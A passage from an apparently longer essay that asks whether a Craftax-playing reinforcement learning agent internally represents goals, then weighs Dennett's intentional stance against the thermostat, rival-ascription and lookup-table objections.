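A preliminary study looked for goals inside an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent gathers resources, crafts tools and fights monsters, and earns a reward the first time it completes each achievement. Its network is a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps.

The researchers first fitted linear probes for goals the agent might be pursuing at a given moment. The probes were accurate, but probes on the raw observation were just as accurate, because what the agent can see and is carrying usually makes it clear what to do next. Adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

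Next, they trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and moved a small part of the changed weights back into the original. Moving 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new reward. The researchers concluded that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which training can strengthen, and found no general mechanism that one could direct at any goal.

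The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive at best. The probe's failure to outperform the observation baseline doesn't show that the agent has no goal state, since the state could be encoded nonlinearly or could hold something the probes weren't trained to detect. Retraining could also have created the cow-hunting that the researchers then transplanted, so the transplant doesn't show that those weights already served that goal. The failed edits are stronger evidence, particularly because changing a single activation could redirect the agent in the maze-and-cheese study.

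If the conclusion is right, the agent behaves as if it had goals but has no state that stands for them, which has different implications on different accounts. On an information account, the activations and the observation both carry plenty of information about goals, and there is no reason to treat the activations as special. On success semantics, a standing tendency in the weights might play the role of a desire, and states that track where the cows are could then have success conditions, but no separate state would have the content "get a cow".

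On the teleosemantic accounts, training could have kept the weights for their effects, so the weights could have a function without representing anything, as a knee-jerk reflex does. Butlin's account would also allow the agent as a whole to have goals without a goal state.

On Dennett's view, the Craftax agent resembles the chess program described as thinking it should get its queen out early. "It wants coal" is a good ascription if it predicts the agent's behaviour. The evidence about reflexes still matters because it suggests where the ascription will fail. If coal-gathering depends on immediate triggers, the agent should do well when coal is in view and badly when getting it takes a long detour.

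### Thermostats, rival ascriptions and lookup tables

Critics have long complained that the intentional stance applies to too many things. Lancaster University's course notes *The Intentional Stance* quote the philosopher Stephen Stich's gloss that any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict it by assuming that it will behave rationally. The notes then ask students whether there is anything the stance couldn't apply to.

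A falling stone is a fairly easy case. As Orseau and colleagues point out, saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the whole path. A thermostat is harder, because "it starts heating when the temperature is too low" and "it wants the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) reports that researchers disagree about whether such systems are agents. Its own "as-if" approach includes them without taking a side, because a study of agency shouldn't ignore simple systems. Dennett's early reply was similar. His definition requires only that ascribing beliefs to these systems predicts what they do, not that they *really* have beliefs.

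A worse kind of permissiveness comes from choosing goals to fit the behaviour. Any deterministic policy maximises a utility function that rewards exactly the choices it makes. MacDermott and colleagues exclude such goals by considering only goals about outcomes, not about the agent's own actions. The bit count also addresses the problem, because a goal that has to list the agent's choices takes at least as many bits as the list itself.

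Dennett largely accepts the objection about rival ascriptions. In *Real Patterns* he imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who predict what a woman called Ella will do from different accounts of her beliefs and desires. Each is right often enough to make money betting on her and treats the misses as noise, but they disagree on some crucial occasions. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account gives her real beliefs. Evidence from inside her head just before she acts might favour one prediction, but an observer would have to leave the intentional stance to use it, and it would show only that the other prediction was one of that account's expected errors.

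Formal work supports the same conclusion. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) counts a system as an agent if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about a partly hidden situation and its actions as rational given those beliefs. The two-door agent seems to have at least two such interpretations. On one, it is 95% sure of the lit door and considers the wall irrelevant. On the other, it is 99% sure when lamp and wall agree and 83% sure when they disagree. It takes the lit door on both interpretations, but *g* is part of a belief only on the second. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) argues that a system generally has many interpretations as an agent, and questions whether one can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents.

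Researchers can test rival interpretations of a network more thoroughly than Brown and Jones could test theirs of Ella, because they can rerun the same episode and put the agent in any room they like. The test with the lamp over the empty door rules out "it wants the apple and learns from experience". The two interpretations above survive every such test because they always give the same prediction about which door the agent will take, and editing *g* doesn't change what either predicts. Unlike Brown and Jones's disagreement about Ella, the difference between these interpretations isn't about anything the agent will do, so a researcher interested only in its choices can ignore it.

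The last objection concerns a machine, imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, that looks up a stored, sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation and never works anything out. It would behave just as one would expect an intelligent speaker to, so the intentional stance would seem to count it as one. The Sokoban version would be a table with a move for every board. If each of the 64 squares can hold any of seven things, there are up to 7⁶⁴ boards, or about 10⁵⁴, although many of them would break the rules.

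In *Real Patterns*, Dennett notes that a single letter could name any of his six frames, but a system able to name every possible 900-dot frame would need names 900 bits long, which saves nothing. A lookup table saves nothing either, because it lists a policy's move in every state, as a bit map lists every dot in a frame. But "It wants the boxes on the targets" describes the table's moves as briefly as it describes the network's, so the pattern in the behaviour is equally real in both. Someone who thinks the table has no beliefs will have to appeal to something inside it, as Fodor does and Dennett declines to do.

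In practice, few agents raise the problem, because such a table is far too large to build or learn. A network with 5 million weights can't store 10⁵⁴ answers, and one that plays well on new levels must be doing something other than looking answers up. The two-door agent is the exception, because the whole table of its behaviour has two entries, one for each side of the lamp, and is as short as any other description of what the agent does.
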